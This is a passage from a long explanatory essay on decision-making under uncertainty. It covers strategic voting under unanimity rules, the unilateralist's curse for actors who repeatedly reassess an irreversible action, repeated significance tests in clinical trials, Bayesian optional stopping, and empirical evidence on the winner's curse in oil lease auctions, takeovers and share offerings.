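A careful voter considers only the cases where her vote could change the outcome. Under unanimity, her vote matters only if everyone else is in favour. If they are, the action is probably good, so she may have reason to approve it despite her own doubts. This is the reverse of the problem under the one-actor rule, where an actor's choice matters only if everyone else holds back.

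Suppose five actors must all agree before an action is taken. The action is equally likely to be good or bad, and the gain if it is good equals the loss if it is bad. Each actor has a private impression that is right 80 percent of the time.

1. If everyone votes honestly, a bad action passes only 0.03 percent of the time, but the group blocks 67 percent of good ones.
2. Consider an actor with an unfavourable impression. If the other four honestly approve, the odds are 256 to 1 that the action is good. Her own impression reduces them to 64 to 1, so she should approve.
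3. If everyone reasons this way, they all approve everything. Their votes then carry no information, and she should follow her own impression after all.
4. In equilibrium, actors with an unfavourable impression approve 56 percent of the time. A bad action then passes 11 percent of the time, and the group blocks 37 percent of good ones.

Under a majority vote, honest actors would make each kind of mistake only 5.8 percent of the time, so unanimity lets through almost twice as many bad actions. In a very large group, unanimity would still let through about 16 percent of bad actions. The effect is weaker if the actors have numerical estimates. With five actors and the best threshold for unanimity, −1.13, an action with V* = −1 goes ahead 5 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent under a majority vote.

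Feddersen and Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998. Part of it, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox", is that when conviction requires a unanimous vote, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above some positive level no matter how large the jury is.

In the example, the strategic voters are correcting a quota that is too strict for their stakes. Voting strategically instead of honestly reduces their overall error rate from 34 percent to 24 percent. If a bad action lost between 64 and 1,024 times as much as a good one gained, unanimity would be the best quota and everyone should vote honestly. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) summarises the general result, due to Austen-Smith and Banks, that when voters are equally competent, honest voting is rational exactly when the quota is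 the best one.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that this isn't always true if competence varies. They imagine an expert who is always right and a colleague who is nearly always right. Ties go to the answer that was more likely beforehand. The colleague should ignore her own impression and always vote for the *less* likely answer, because the expert's vote then decides the outcome.

One reply to the paradox is that real jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the model. If the five actors in the example shared their impressions honestly, they could all vote for whatever the combined evidence favoured, and the quota would hardly matter. With mistrials, a lone juror who refuses to convict may cause a new trial rather than an acquittal. But voters can't always put an intuition into words, and the voting rule may affect how much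 they discuss. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. People who want different things may also mislead one another. Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, analyse a proposer who can misreport her findings and needs to persuade only the person least likely to agree.

Experiments partly support the theory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than predicted. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that people still vote strategically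 without being told how reliable their information is.

Those findings are compatible because a little strategic voting does limited damage. If the five actors approved against their own impressions 25 percent of the time instead of 56 percent, a harmful action would pass only 1 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would still prevent more harmful actions than a majority vote, though it would block 56 percent of good ones.

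### Who should have a vote?

The simplest electorate is everyone who could take the action alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider this practical because such people are often fairly easy to identify, but they also raise several objections. For example, a vote among three capable actors seems unfair if two of them favour an action that will affect millions of others, nearly all of whom think it harmful. The electorate could instead include everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge.

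A vote among those able to act may also be skewed, because some people chose not to acquire that ability when they judged the action to be a bad idea. Suppose twenty companies consider developing a technology whose use has a true value of V* = −1. On average, about three of them will have a favourable estimate. If only those three develop it and then vote on whether to use it, they may all agree, so even a rule requiring unanimous consent would not prevent its use. Counting the other seventeen would reverse the result, but someone would have to know that they had considered and rejected the technology.

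There is also a case for denying a vote to some actors who could go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to respect a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Letting it vote would give it influence over the others without binding it, and excluding it might encourage nations to commit to respecting the result. But the fifth nation could still act alone, so the vote would restrain only the four that agreed to respect it.

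## Can one actor who keeps reassessing a risk make the same error?

A committee that votes against an action can usually vote again, and a single actor who decides to wait can reconsider, but no one can take back released aerosols or published model weights. If an actor assesses an action up to k times and goes ahead after the first favourable result, the action happens unless all k assessments are unfavourable. Likewise, when any one of k actors can act alone, the action happens unless all k hold back.

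Repeated reassessment leads to the opposite error when refusal is final. If a company reviews its projects every year and permanently drops any that fail, each review works like a veto, and a good project could be wrongly dropped at any of them.

How closely one actor resembles a crowd depends on what it does with its earlier assessments. The table gives the chance that a single developer considering a publication with V* = −1 has published by a given assessment. Its assessments are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one. The developer publishes as soon as its latest result (second column) or the average of all its results so far (third column) is above zero.

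| Number of assessments | Earlier results discarded | All results averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 19.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19.9% |

### Why memory makes such a difference

The second column is the formula for n actors, with assessments in place of actors. The third takes more work:

1. The average of n results is above zero exactly when their sum is. The sum has a mean of −n and a standard deviation of √n, so the chance that it is above zero is F(−√n), where F is the standard normal distribution.
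2. This chance is 15.9 percent after one assessment, 7.9 percent after two and 4.2 percent after three. Adding these up would overcount, because a sum that is above zero after two assessments was often above zero after one.
3. Spitzer's identity, a result about random walks, deals with the overlap. As Janssen and van Leeuwaarden (2007), in *On Lerch's transcendent and the Gaussian random walk*, write it for normal steps, the chance that the sum is never above zero is exp(−[F(−1) + F(−√2)/2 + F(−√3)/3 + …]).
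4. The terms in the brackets are 0.159, 0.039, 0.014, 0.006, 0.003 and so on, and they add up to 0.2225. The chance of never publishing is therefore exp(−0.2225), or 80.05 percent, which leaves 19.9 percent.

Janssen and van Leeuwaarden also give a different series for the same probability, using the Riemann zeta function, which also comes to 80.05 percent. The identity doesn't require normal errors, because it also follows from a theorem of Sparre Andersen, which Schulte-Geers and Stadje (2016) state in *Small drift limit theorems for random walks* for independent steps from any one distribution.

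As results accumulate, their errors cancel and the average settles near −1. If the average hasn't risen above zero early on, it probably never will. The first assessment accounts for about four fifths of the total risk.

Memory protects less against mildly harmful actions, because the average settles closer to zero. At V* = −0.1, the developer publishes 46 percent of the time after one assessment, but 87 percent of the time if it can reassess indefinitely. At V* = −2, unlimited reassessment raises the chance of publication only from 2.3 to 2.4 percent.

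The developer also has to remember all its assessments. If it averages only the latest five, that average never stops fluctuating, so the developer will eventually publish. At V* = −1, the chance that it has published passes one half after roughly 75 assessments.

Averaging can't remove an error that every assessment shares. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ever publishing at V* = −1 rises from 19.9 percent to about 23 percent. In about 8 percent of cases, the shared error is so large that the average settles above zero, and further assessments only make the developer more confident in its mistake.

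### Should it act on the first favourable average?

Reassessment can also make a developer less likely to miss a good publication. At V* = +1, a developer that assesses once fails to publish 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for one that assesses five times and uses a running average.

Suppose, as before, that true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 billion. With one assessment, the average gain per possible publication is $2.8 billion. If the developer can reassess without limit and uses the running average of the results, the gain is about $3.2 billion, ignoring the cost of delay. If the developer discards earlier results, the gain with five assessments is $2.1 billion.

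The developer would do better still to make five assessments, average them and decide once, which yields $3.6 billion. Publishing at the first favourable average gives up the chance to learn more. If the first estimate is barely above zero, publishing immediately is worth almost nothing on average. Making one more assessment before deciding is worth about $1.6 billion, because the developer can still hold back if the new assessment is unfavourable. It should therefore wait unless the delay would cost more than that. When more useful evidence is coming, the estimate should be further above zero before an irreversible action is taken.

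### Repeated tests in medicine

Medical statisticians ran into this problem in clinical trials. In a standard significance test, researchers conclude that two treatments differ if data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the treatments are equally good. If they test once, the false positive rate is 5 percent. Many of them test the accumulating data every few months and stop when they find a difference, which raises that rate.

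Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published a mathematical treatment of such repeated tests in 1969. In 1974 McPherson put the main results into two small tables for doctors, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false positive as 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five, 19 percent with ten and 37 percent with a hundred. With five independent tests the chance would be 23 percent, but it is lower in a trial because each test reuses the earlier patients' data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19 percent for five tests, which is Pocock's figure for ten.

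Although each test in the trial uses all the data collected so far, the trial's false-positive rate tends to 100 percent, while the developer's risk levels off at 19.9 percent. The developer's average must miss the true value by a fixed amount to cross zero. In the trial, the true difference is zero, and the observed difference needed for significance shrinks as fast as the noise does as patients accumulate, so later tests are no less likely than earlier ones to give a false positive. The rate rises very slowly, however, and the chance of at least one false positive in a thousand tests is only 53 percent.

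Pocock surveyed a random sample of registered cancer trials, and 40 investigators replied. Thirty-three had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who said whether they had rules for stopping early, 22 had none.

### Corrections for repeated looks

The simplest correction is to apply a stricter standard at every look. According to Pocock, a trial with five planned looks should require a significance level of 1.58 percent at each, instead of 5 percent, to keep the overall error rate at 5 percent. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the difference was significant at the 5 percent level but not at 1.58 percent, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive."

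A second kind of boundary, due to O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a single test. This suits irreversible decisions, since waiting is most valuable when most of the evidence is still to come. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe its use in a trial of the heart drug propranolol with 3,837 patients. At the sixth of seven planned looks, the difference in deaths reached 2.82 standard errors, above the boundary of 2.23. After considering several other factors, the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early.

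Critics later pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date, while the method assumed equal amounts of new data between looks. Lan and DeMets responded with a method usually called *alpha spending*. Before the trial, researchers decide how much of the permitted 5 percent error rate they may have used by the time they have a given share of the data. They can then choose the number and timing of the looks as they go. According to research that DeMets and Lan cite, someone who deliberately times the looks to get a positive result can at worst roughly double the error rate, and can raise it much less under the usual schedules.

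*Always-valid tests* need no schedule. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that a treatment has no effect. The bettor starts with $1, and the bets are fair if the claim is true, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Researchers who declare an effect only at $20 can therefore look as often as they like and keep the error rate at or below 5 percent. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with a hundred looks. Ordinary tests gave a false positive in 37.6 percent of them and an always-valid test in 2.2 percent. However, an always-valid test is less likely to detect a real effect by a given sample size than the best test designed for that size.

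If the developer plans five assessments and can't combine them, it should use the threshold for five actors, 1.13 standard deviations. If it can combine them, it should do that first and then require a larger margin in the early rounds.

### Does a Bayesian need any correction?

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that looking repeatedly weakens the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data, and the result is the same whether the researcher planned to stop at that point or stopped because the data looked good. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) traces this argument to Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage, and repeats a simulation by Jeffrey Rouder, who collected data until the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis or he had 25 observations. When the calculated odds were ten to one, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true about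 ten times as often as the other.

The same holds for the developer. If its prior is right, whatever it publishes is worth more than zero on average, given everything it knows. The 19.9 percent applies to publications with V* = −1, but the developer never knows when it faces one. Smith and Winkler drew the same distinction when they explained why shrunken estimates don't disappoint. In a discussion with Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* in 1962, Armitage agreed that the final probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against Bayesian methods.

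Bayesian methods can also limit false positives. The *Bayes factor* measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. When the hypothesis of no effect is fully specified, the Bayes factor against it behaves like the bettor's winnings, so if there is no effect, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. Researchers who stop at a weaker standard will make more errors. In John Kruschke's simulated coin flips, which *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) summarises, stopping on a Bayes factor led to a fair coin being wrongly rejected just over 20 percent of the time.

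Extra assessments helped the developer when its prior was correct, but the guarantee that it gains on average depends on that prior. Suppose it believes that possible publications are worth zero on average, when the true average is −$10 billion. If it assesses each publication once, it loses an average of $0.2 billion. With unlimited assessments and a running average, it loses an average of $0.3 billion, because it gets more chances to act on an estimate it should have distrusted.

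de Heide and Grünwald think wrong priors are common, because researchers often choose standard ones for convenience. One popular prior for a coin's bias treats extreme biases as much more likely than near-fairness. Someone who believed it should be willing to win 11 cents if the coin almost always lands the same way up and lose a dollar if it is almost fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet. In simulations with fixed effects instead of effects drawn from the prior, the calculated odds were somewhat wrong when the sample size was set in advance and much further off with optional stopping.

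A Bayesian also has to use all the evidence. Suppose four assessments each put a publication's value at −$10 billion and a fifth puts it at +$10 billion. With the correct prior, all five together imply a value of −$5 billion, but the fifth alone implies +$5 billion. Simonsohn's *Posterior-Hacking* (2014) argues that selective reporting invalidates Bayesian results as much as it does ordinary significance tests. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) examines how such an analysis goes wrong, using imagined tests for links between particular jellybean colours and acne. A developer that discards its earlier assessments makes the same mistake, and no choice of prior can make up for the missing evidence.

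American drug regulation accommodates both views. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance emphasises simulating how a Bayesian trial would perform and, where appropriate, adjusting its stopping rule to meet the usual error rate. In some cases, a company and the agency can agree on a design that doesn't meet that rate but can be justified in other ways.

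### New consultants, new tests and new leaders

Few organisations throw away an unfavourable report, but they can fail to take it into account in other ways. If consultants advise against a project, a company can get a fresh assessment by hiring new ones and not showing them the first report. Averaging the two reports would still give weight to the first, but acting on the second because it is newer would ignore it.

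A change of leadership can have the same effect. A new chief executive may reopen a project that her predecessor rejected three times, knowing that he rejected it but not why. She should still treat the three refusals as evidence, just as an actor treats the inaction of others as evidence. The refusals count for less if he rejected every project, or if all three relied on the same study.

Results are harder to judge when the test has changed. If engineers find a real fault in a safety test, they should give its result less weight, and a better test may justify reversing the decision. But people look harder for faults in a test that gave an unwelcome result. It would help to decide what counts as a fault before seeing the result, and to check favourable tests just as closely. If engineers change the product between tests, its true value may change too, which would make the old results only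 partly relevant.

Adding data is closer to the case with memory. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who like an idea, get an inconclusive result, add participants and test again, often believing this is a legitimate way to increase the study's power. They are partly right. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* notes that the practice makes real effects easier to detect but also raises the rate of false positives.

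The unilateralist's curse gets worse when several actors each reassess. With five developers and V* = −1, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 58 percent with a single assessment each to 67 percent if each reassesses indefinitely and averages its results. If each makes four assessments and relies each time on only the latest, there are twenty separate chances of a mistake, and the probability is 97 percent. An outsider who counted only the five developers would badly underestimate the risk.

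## Does the winner's curse show up in oil leases, takeovers and share offerings?

Bidders can lower their bids to allow for the winner's curse, so the winner of an auction does not necessarily lose money. Researchers studying real auctions therefore have to distinguish the selection effect, which should always be present, from the mistake of ignoring it. Oil leases are well suited to this because the American government announces every bid and drilling later shows roughly what each tract was worth.

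### What do the gaps between bids show?

Capen, Clapp and Campbell were struck by how much bids for the same tract differed. Thaler reports that the highest serious bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and occasionally a hundred times. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winning bid was at least twice the second-highest on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times on 26 percent.

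The winning bid for an oil lease is still often far above the next one. Walls's *Winner's curse* examined deep-water leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 2000 to 2018. For blocks with at least two bidders, the winning bid has averaged slightly more than double the next one since 2010. In 2012, Statoil paid $126 million more than it needed to for a single block.

These gaps would appear even if every company bid perfectly, though Walls treats them as overbidding. Suppose the logarithms of four companies' estimates follow a normal curve, with a typical error of a factor of 2.6, and each company bids the same percentage of its estimate. The highest bid will then typically be about double the second-highest, whatever that percentage is. Wide gaps show that the estimates are noisy, which makes the curse possible. To find out whether companies correct for the curse, we have to compare their bids with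 what the tracts turned out to be worth.

### Did the leases pay?

The three engineers thought the leases had paid badly, and wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had returned "something less than the local credit union". Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen later examined the 1,223 Gulf leases that the government sold from 1954 to 1969. According to Thaler's account of their 1983 study, 62 percent of the leases were dry, another 16 percent produced something but lost money, and only 22 percent were profitable. At a discount rate of 12.5 percent, the average loss was $192,128 per lease. The average winning bid was $2.2 million, so bids about 9 percent lower would have earned a 12.5 percent return on average.

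Mead, Sorensen and colleagues (1980), in *Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales*, had already estimated the annual return on these leases at 9.0 percent after tax, compared with 11.5 percent in American manufacturing. The return was lower when more companies bid:

| Number of bidders | Leases | Annual return after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 245 | 10.5% |
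| 3 or 4 | 254 | 10.0% |
| 5 or more | 313 | 7.8% |

The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary competition. In the earlier auction example, a fully rational winner's expected profit fell from $12 million to $7.5 million when the number of bidders rose from four to seven. Mead and colleagues took the low returns as evidence that the oil companies were competing rather than rigging the sales. However, competition alone should lower returns only to the normal level. Mead and colleagues also concluded that companies had consistently overestimated the value of *wildcat* tracts, which are in areas where nobody has drilled yet.

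Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, reached a more favourable result from largely the same leases. They estimated that the companies made $1.95 billion in total, or $1.63 million per lease, in 1972 dollars.

Much of the disagreement comes from the discount rate, which converts future income into its value at the time of the sale. A million dollars received 15 years later is worth $481,000 at 5 percent, the rate that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used, but only $171,000 at 12.5 percent. Their rate excludes inflation and the 12.5 percent rate includes it, but the two would be equivalent only if prices rose by about 7 percent a year.

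Another problem is that oil prices rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which nobody bidding in the 1960s could have foreseen. Counting this windfall can make a bad bid look good, so Thaler finds the low returns in the 1983 study all the more striking. But Mead, Moesidjord and Sorensen (1986), in *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*, think that price controls and a windfall tax kept the prices most companies received close to what they had expected. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau avoided the problem by assuming that inflation-adjusted prices stayed at their level in the year of each sale. However, they left out the cost of exploring before the sale, which makes the leases look more profitable than they were.

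Average profits therefore can't settle the matter. A reasonable change in the assumptions can turn the average lease from a loss into a gain.

### Would lower bids have earned more?

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also asked what each company would have earned if it had bid differently. These comparisons depend less on the discount rate. They first calculated the profit each company would have made if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. The average was $3.76 million per tract, compared with $1.63 million for the tracts that companies actually won. Part of this gap would exist anyway, because losing bids are lower and good tracts attract more losing bids. But we would also expect a gap if companies tend to win the tracts they have overestimated.

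Next, they multiplied all of each company's bids by a constant, kept its rivals' bids the same, and looked for the constant that would have earned the company the most. This constant should be close to one for a company that was already bidding as well as possible. It was below one for 12 of the 18 companies and groups of companies. Thaler puts the median for all 18 at 0.68, so a typical bidder would have gained by cutting its bids by about a third. Standard Oil of California would have made $358 million instead of $196 million if it had bid 30 percent as much.

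Texaco did worst. It lost $374 million on the 44 tracts it won, and its best constant was 0.15. It was also the only bidder that would have lost money on average if it had won every tract it bid on. A selection effect can't explain that, because the calculation includes the tracts where Texaco was outbid. Its estimates must have been too high because of optimism bias.

However, the researchers chose each company's best constant in hindsight, by trying about 40 values and keeping the most profitable one, so the estimated improvement is itself subject to the optimizer's curse. In a few cases, the results on one or two tracts noticeably changed the best constant. If luck alone had put each of the 18 bidders' constants above or below one, independently and with equal probability, at least 12 would have been below one about 12 percent of the time. The number of overbidders is therefore only suggestive,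 and the size of some of their losses is more convincing.

### How many rivals did they expect?

On wildcat tracts with seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average. Companies may have failed to shade their bids enough when they had many rivals. But a company doesn't know how many others will bid, so it will shade too little when unusually many turn up and too much when few do. Its gains on the other tracts can then offset its losses on the crowded ones, so it may be making no mistake on average. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau considered this explanation at least as plausible as the winner's curse.

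Inexperience doesn't explain the losses well, because tracts with many bidders did even worse relative to the others in the later sales. Mead and colleagues also found no sign that returns on wildcat leases improved over time.

Kagel notes that economists who doubted the winner's curse had a more cynical explanation available, that oil companies complained about it to get their rivals to bid less. There was some basis for this suspicion. AAPG Explorer reports that Atlantic's vice-president for research recognised the plan to publish as "legalized collusion". But a self-interested motive for publishing a result doesn't make it false. There is also little evidence that the companies had agreed to bid low. If they had, each could have gained by secretly bidding more, and most of the best constants would have been above one.

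If the 1971 paper was meant to lower everyone's bids, it had no obvious success. The average winning bid rose from $2.2 million in 1954–1969 to $10.9 million in 1970–1975, according to Mead and colleagues. The oil market changed so much in those years that nobody can say what the bids would have been without the paper.

### Did the largest bidders correct for the curse?

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, dealt with bidders' uncertainty about their rivals by counting potential bidders instead of actual ones. For each of 1,260 wildcat tracts, they counted how many of the 12 most active companies and consortia had bid on that tract or others nearby. A company might not know who would bid on a particular tract, but it could find out who was exploring the area.

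They then compared the average value of all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with that of the tracts which such a bid won. Averaged over all bids, the tracts won were worth $2.7 million less when there were up to six potential bidders and $6.1 million less when there were more, in 1982 dollars. The theory predicts both the gap and its increase with competition.

The companies appear to have expected this. At every level of bidding, they bid less on average than the tracts they won were worth. Their average profit per tract was about the same at both levels of competition, whereas companies that ignored the curse should have earned much less when they had more rivals. The researchers also tested and rejected a model in which bidders ignore what winning implies.

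When companies had many potential rivals, their bidding was close to the best strategy, except for very low and very high bids. When they had few rivals, they tended to overestimate the tracts' value and bid too much, although they still made money on average. Texaco was again an exception because it bid more than its tracts were worth on average, even before allowing for the effect of winning.

This study also used a 5 percent discount rate, and a higher rate would reduce the profits. Each bidder spent several hundred thousand dollars per tract on surveys, whether or not it won, and the profits had to cover that expense.

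Joint bids provide another kind of evidence. Before late 1975, any group of oil companies could legally bid together, which let them pool their estimates and avoid competing. Yet only 18.6 percent of the bids by the 12 most active bidders were joint. Hendricks, Porter and Tan suggest in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (2003) that fear of the curse explains this. Most companies don't bid on a doubtful tract because they expect that winning would mean they had overestimated its value. A company with a favourable estimate can then win the tract cheaply by itself, so it has little reason to bid jointly.

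Their theory predicts fewer joint bids on less promising tracts. They tested this on tracts with two to four potential bidders from a group of ten large companies that often bid jointly. Of the group's bids, 29.5 percent were joint when Shell, which had a reputation for superior geology, was also interested in the area, compared with 9.5 percent when it wasn't. This fits the theory, though companies may have had other reasons to work together on the more valuable tracts.

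These tests assume that a tract is worth about the same to every company. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*, tested this assumption while allowing for differences between tracts that bidders can see but researchers can't. They found evidence of common values, which ignoring those differences would have obscured.

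The selection effect is clear in the oil leases, and companies only partly corrected for it. Most of the large companies shaded their bids substantially, but some still bid too much, and Texaco bid far too much.

### Do companies overpay in takeovers?

A company that takes over another usually pays well above the market price for its shares. The target's shareholders make a large profit, while the buyer gains little or nothing. Thaler describes an explanation that Richard Roll proposed in 1986 and called the *hubris hypothesis*. Suppose the market price is the best available estimate of what a company is worth, and a merger would add no value. Potential buyers still make their own estimates, some too high and some too low. A buyer whose estimate is below the market price makes no offer, since the shareholders would refuse it, so only overestimates lead to offers.

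This selection effect occurs even with one potential buyer. If the buyer's estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 20 percent of the market price, the estimates that lead to an offer are 16 percent too high on average. With ten potential buyers and independent errors, the highest estimate is 31 percent too high on average. Like a naive actor, Roll's buyer doesn't ask why the market price is lower or why nobody else has made an offer.

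If Roll is right, the announcement of a takeover should raise the target's share price and lower the buyer's. Their combined value should fall slightly because of transaction costs. Roll thought the available data fitted these predictions, but he claimed only that there was "no really convincing evidence" against his hypothesis. We would also expect buyers to gain little or nothing if several well-informed companies competed for each target.

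*Do auctions induce a winner's curse?* (Boone and Mulherin, 2008) compared these two explanations. If buyers ignore the curse, their returns should be lower when more companies compete for the target and when its value is more uncertain. Boone and Mulherin measured competition during the private sale process, before the public announcement, and found that neither competition nor uncertainty significantly reduced buyers' returns. They concluded that buyers roughly break even because the market is competitive, not because they suffer from the curse.

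However, they measured returns by how share prices moved around the announcement, which can mislead. The NBER's *Evidence on the Long-Run Effects of Mergers*, a research summary, points out that a bid may reveal other information about the buyer, and that the market may misjudge the deal. Thaler also notes that the investors most optimistic about a merger are likely to own the buyer's shares, so the share price may itself be too high unless enough pessimists bet against it.

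A better test would compare the buyer with an otherwise identical company that didn't make the purchase. The buyer's own past is a poor substitute because companies that have been unusually successful often do less well afterwards, whether or not they buy anything. In a study Thaler cites, successful bidders had beaten the market by 14.3 percent in the period before the merger.

Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018), in *Winning by Losing*, made a closer comparison using contests that either bidder could have won. The loser's later performance shows roughly how the winner would have done without the merger. In the three years before the merger, winners and losers had very similar share returns, profits and other accounting measures. In the three years after it, the losers outperformed the winners by 24 percent. Their 2012 working paper reports a gap of 14 percent in an international sample,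 and shows that share prices around the announcement did not reveal the winners' poor performance.

This is strong evidence that winning these contests was costly, but overpayment may not explain the whole loss. If a target costs a fifth of what the buyer is worth, even a worthless target would reduce the buyer's value by only 20 percent. A gap of 24 percent would require some further harm, such as too much debt or trouble running the combined company. Malmendier and colleagues found that winners took on more debt, and that those who paid in cash did especially badly. A bidder could have allowed perfectly for the winner's curse in its bid and still have managed the merger badly.

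Most takeovers also involve no close public contest, and the companies that fight hardest for a target may be unusually prone to overpaying. Winners of close contests did badly, but the data don't show how much of their loss came from ignoring that winning suggested they had overvalued the target. The data also don't show clearly whether takeover buyers in general correct for the curse.

### Do ordinary investors get the worst new shares?

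When the government auctions an oil tract next to a known deposit, the companies that own neighbouring tracts know far more than the other bidders because they have their own drilling results. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that neighbours who won kept 42 percent of the tract's net value as profit, while outsiders who won kept only 6 percent. An outsider is most likely to win when the neighbours have seen something that discourages them from bidding.

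*Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (Kevin Rock, 1986) used the same idea to explain why companies tend to sell shares for less than they are worth when they first go public. In Rock's model, the price is fixed in advance, so an investor can't lower her bid and can only decide whether to order shares. If investors order more shares than are available, each receives only part of her order.

Suppose a company offers a million shares at $10 each. Half of such issues are good, with shares worth $12, and half are bad, with shares worth $8. Ordinary investors can't tell them apart, and together they order a million shares of every issue. Informed investors can tell, and they order another 667,000 shares of every good issue. An ordinary investor who orders 100 shares then receives 60 of a good issue but all 100 of a bad one.

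| | Good issue | Bad issue |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each share | $12 | $8 |
| Shares received from an order of 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Result at a price of $10 | $120 gain | $200 loss |
| Result at a price of $9.50 | $150 gain | $150 loss |

A price of $10 equals the shares' average value, but ordinary investors lose an average of $40 per order. If they realise this, they will stop ordering. The informed investors can't afford to buy a whole issue alone, so the company has to lower the price to $9.50 to keep the ordinary investors. New shares are then worth about 5 percent more than their price on average, but ordinary investors only break even, and the informed investors get all the benefit of the discount.

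To test the model, we need to know how many shares investors received, because an average of price rises gives a good issue the same weight whether an investor received all of her order or almost none of it. Singapore was a good place for a test because a ballot decided who received shares when there were too many orders. Koh and Walter (1989), in *A Direct Test of Rock's Model of the Pricing of Unseasoned Issues*, found that new shares there rose by an average of 27 percent when trading began. Once they allowed for the chance of receiving shares, the average return fell to about 1 percent.

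Matti Keloharju found a strong winner's curse in Finnish share offerings in a 1993 study. Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh (2003), in *Allocations, Adverse Selection, and Cascades in IPOs*, found one in Israel, where an average gain of 12 percent became a loss of about 1 percent once they accounted for how many shares investors actually received. Orders for Israeli issues also tended to be either very high or very low, as if investors were watching what others did. An investor who received everything she ordered had reason to worry, because it meant that few others had wanted the shares.

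These results support Rock's account of who gets the shares, though sellers may have other reasons to set low prices. In Singapore, the discount was just about large enough to make up for the selection effect. In Israel it was slightly too small, so investors who ordered shares in every issue lost a little. In this market, sellers mostly make the correction by lowering the price. An ordinary investor in Singapore could break even without knowing about the winner's curse, because sellers had to price shares low enough to attract ordinary investors.

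### Would first-time actors make the same correction?

The best evidence that bidders correct for the winner's curse comes from the most experienced ones. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter tested only the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often, because they thought the hundreds of occasional bidders were probably less informed. In the 1987 study, companies that had each bid on fewer than 99 tracts together made $168 million, but would have made $275 million if they had cut their bids by 40 percent. Experience did not guarantee good bidding, though. Standard Oil of California bid on 398 tracts and should have cut its bids by more than 40 percent.

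Oil companies could also learn from their results, but slowly. After each sale, they saw how far their bids were above the others, and drilling later showed how accurate their estimates had been. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the results often took five to ten years to become clear, by which time the managers responsible had been promoted or transferred. Atlantic developed its strategy only after one sale had left it short of money, and then used it for more than 30 years. Capen recalled that the strategy saved the company about $300 million in a single sale.

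A laboratory deciding for the first time whether to publish a dangerous method has no such record. It can't compare its estimate with those of laboratories that decided against publishing, unless they have shared theirs, and it may never learn what would have happened if it had held back. If publication causes a disaster, the laboratory will learn of its mistake too late to prevent the harm.

The unilateralist's curse also lacks the financial pressure that corrects mistakes in markets. An oil company that keeps overpaying eventually runs out of money, and a company that sets too high a price for its shares can't sell them. A laboratory that wrongly publishes its findings faces no such limit, so it could repeat the mistake many times.

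## Do people learn to correct for the winner's curse in experiments?

If experience teaches people to correct for the winner's curse, they should learn fastest in a laboratory. Bidders there can find out within minutes what the item was worth and see what everyone else bid, whereas an oil company may wait years to learn what a tract was worth.

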